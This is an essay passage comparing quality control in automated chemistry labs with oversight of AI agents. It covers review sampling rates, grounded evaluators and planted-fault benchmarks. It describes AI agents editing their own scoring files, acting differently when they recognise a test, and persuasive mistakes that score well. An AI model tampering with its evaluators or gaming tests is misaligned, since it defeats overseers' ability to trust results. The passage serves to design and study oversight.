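Occasional checks are much less useful for an AI agent that can edit the files used to score it. A laboratory might run a control once a day because its detector drifts slowly, but an agent can change a scoring file in a second. The team would have to check at every run that the evaluator matches the approved version, using a system the agent can't edit. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test, whereas a reaction gives the same yield whether or not it is a control.

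Laboratory work usually leaves people more time for review than the work of other AI agents does. RoboChem-Flex produced a result about once an hour. During the agent's 128-hour campaign, the platform worked for 34 hours and was idle for 94, mostly at night or while people prepared the hardware. The Toronto replays assumed 15 minutes per injection, or four an hour. By contrast, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested could take up to 40 steps in an hour, and a company may run many agents at once. Some laboratory systems are faster, however, and RAISE can measure about one contact angle a minute.

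Nobody can carefully approve every step at that rate. A team can approve limits for a whole task, as the Toronto researcher did, and require permission only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing software. Reading a random sample of the other actions would help to find repeated faults. If a reviewer reads 5% of them, the chance of seeing at least one of ten faulty actions is

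1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A single faulty action has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so sampling is a poor safeguard against a mistake that does serious damage the first time it happens.

Laboratories also have a physical result to measure. The amount of hydrogen in a vial, for example, doesn't depend on how well an agent describes it, although a chromatograph can measure it incorrectly. King points out that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, and Li argues that methods of automated research differ in whether their evaluators are independent, reliable and grounded in the world.

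Some software can be checked equally well or better. For example, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. However, Li notes that passing a formal test or benchmark supports only the claim that a result meets the stated constraints.

Many office tasks have no such check. If an agent writes a market analysis or advises on whom to hire, its score is often somebody's opinion of the text, and a persuasive mistake can score well. A reviewer can verify the figures and quotations. The company can also compare the agent's predictions with what later happens, but that might take a year, and by then it will have acted on the advice.

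### What laboratories could learn from AI oversight

A sceptic could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that laboratories have more to learn from research on AI oversight than to teach it. Prasad and colleagues planted faults they understood, judged 1,258 runs and measured how much a warning helped. By contrast, most of the laboratory faults were each found by chance in a single campaign, and none of those laboratories measured how often its checks would catch such a fault.

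Even Toronto's carefully designed controls allowed the injection limit to change outside the approval step. Machine-learning researchers also routinely keep test data hidden, while the A-Lab's original method did not even describe a competing fit that left out the target.

The sceptic is right about testing oversight, but the argument is weaker for checking new results. BaitBench has hidden answers because its designers built the problems. An agent doing original research has no answer key, like a chemist with an unfamiliar powder. The chemist can make the material again, measure it by another method and try to explain the reading with something already known. Research agents will need the same habits whenever nobody can supply a hidden test.

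Laboratories could in turn borrow BaitBench's design. In a campaign that measures a protein by its green glow, one person could add a harmless fluorescent dye to the list of available ingredients without telling the rest of the team. The dye would raise the reading without producing more protein. The laboratory could then record whether the search settled on recipes containing the dye, and whether anyone noticed before writing up the result. A separate short campaign would be best for this test, because the inflated readings would otherwise distort the surrogate model's predictions for genuine recipes.
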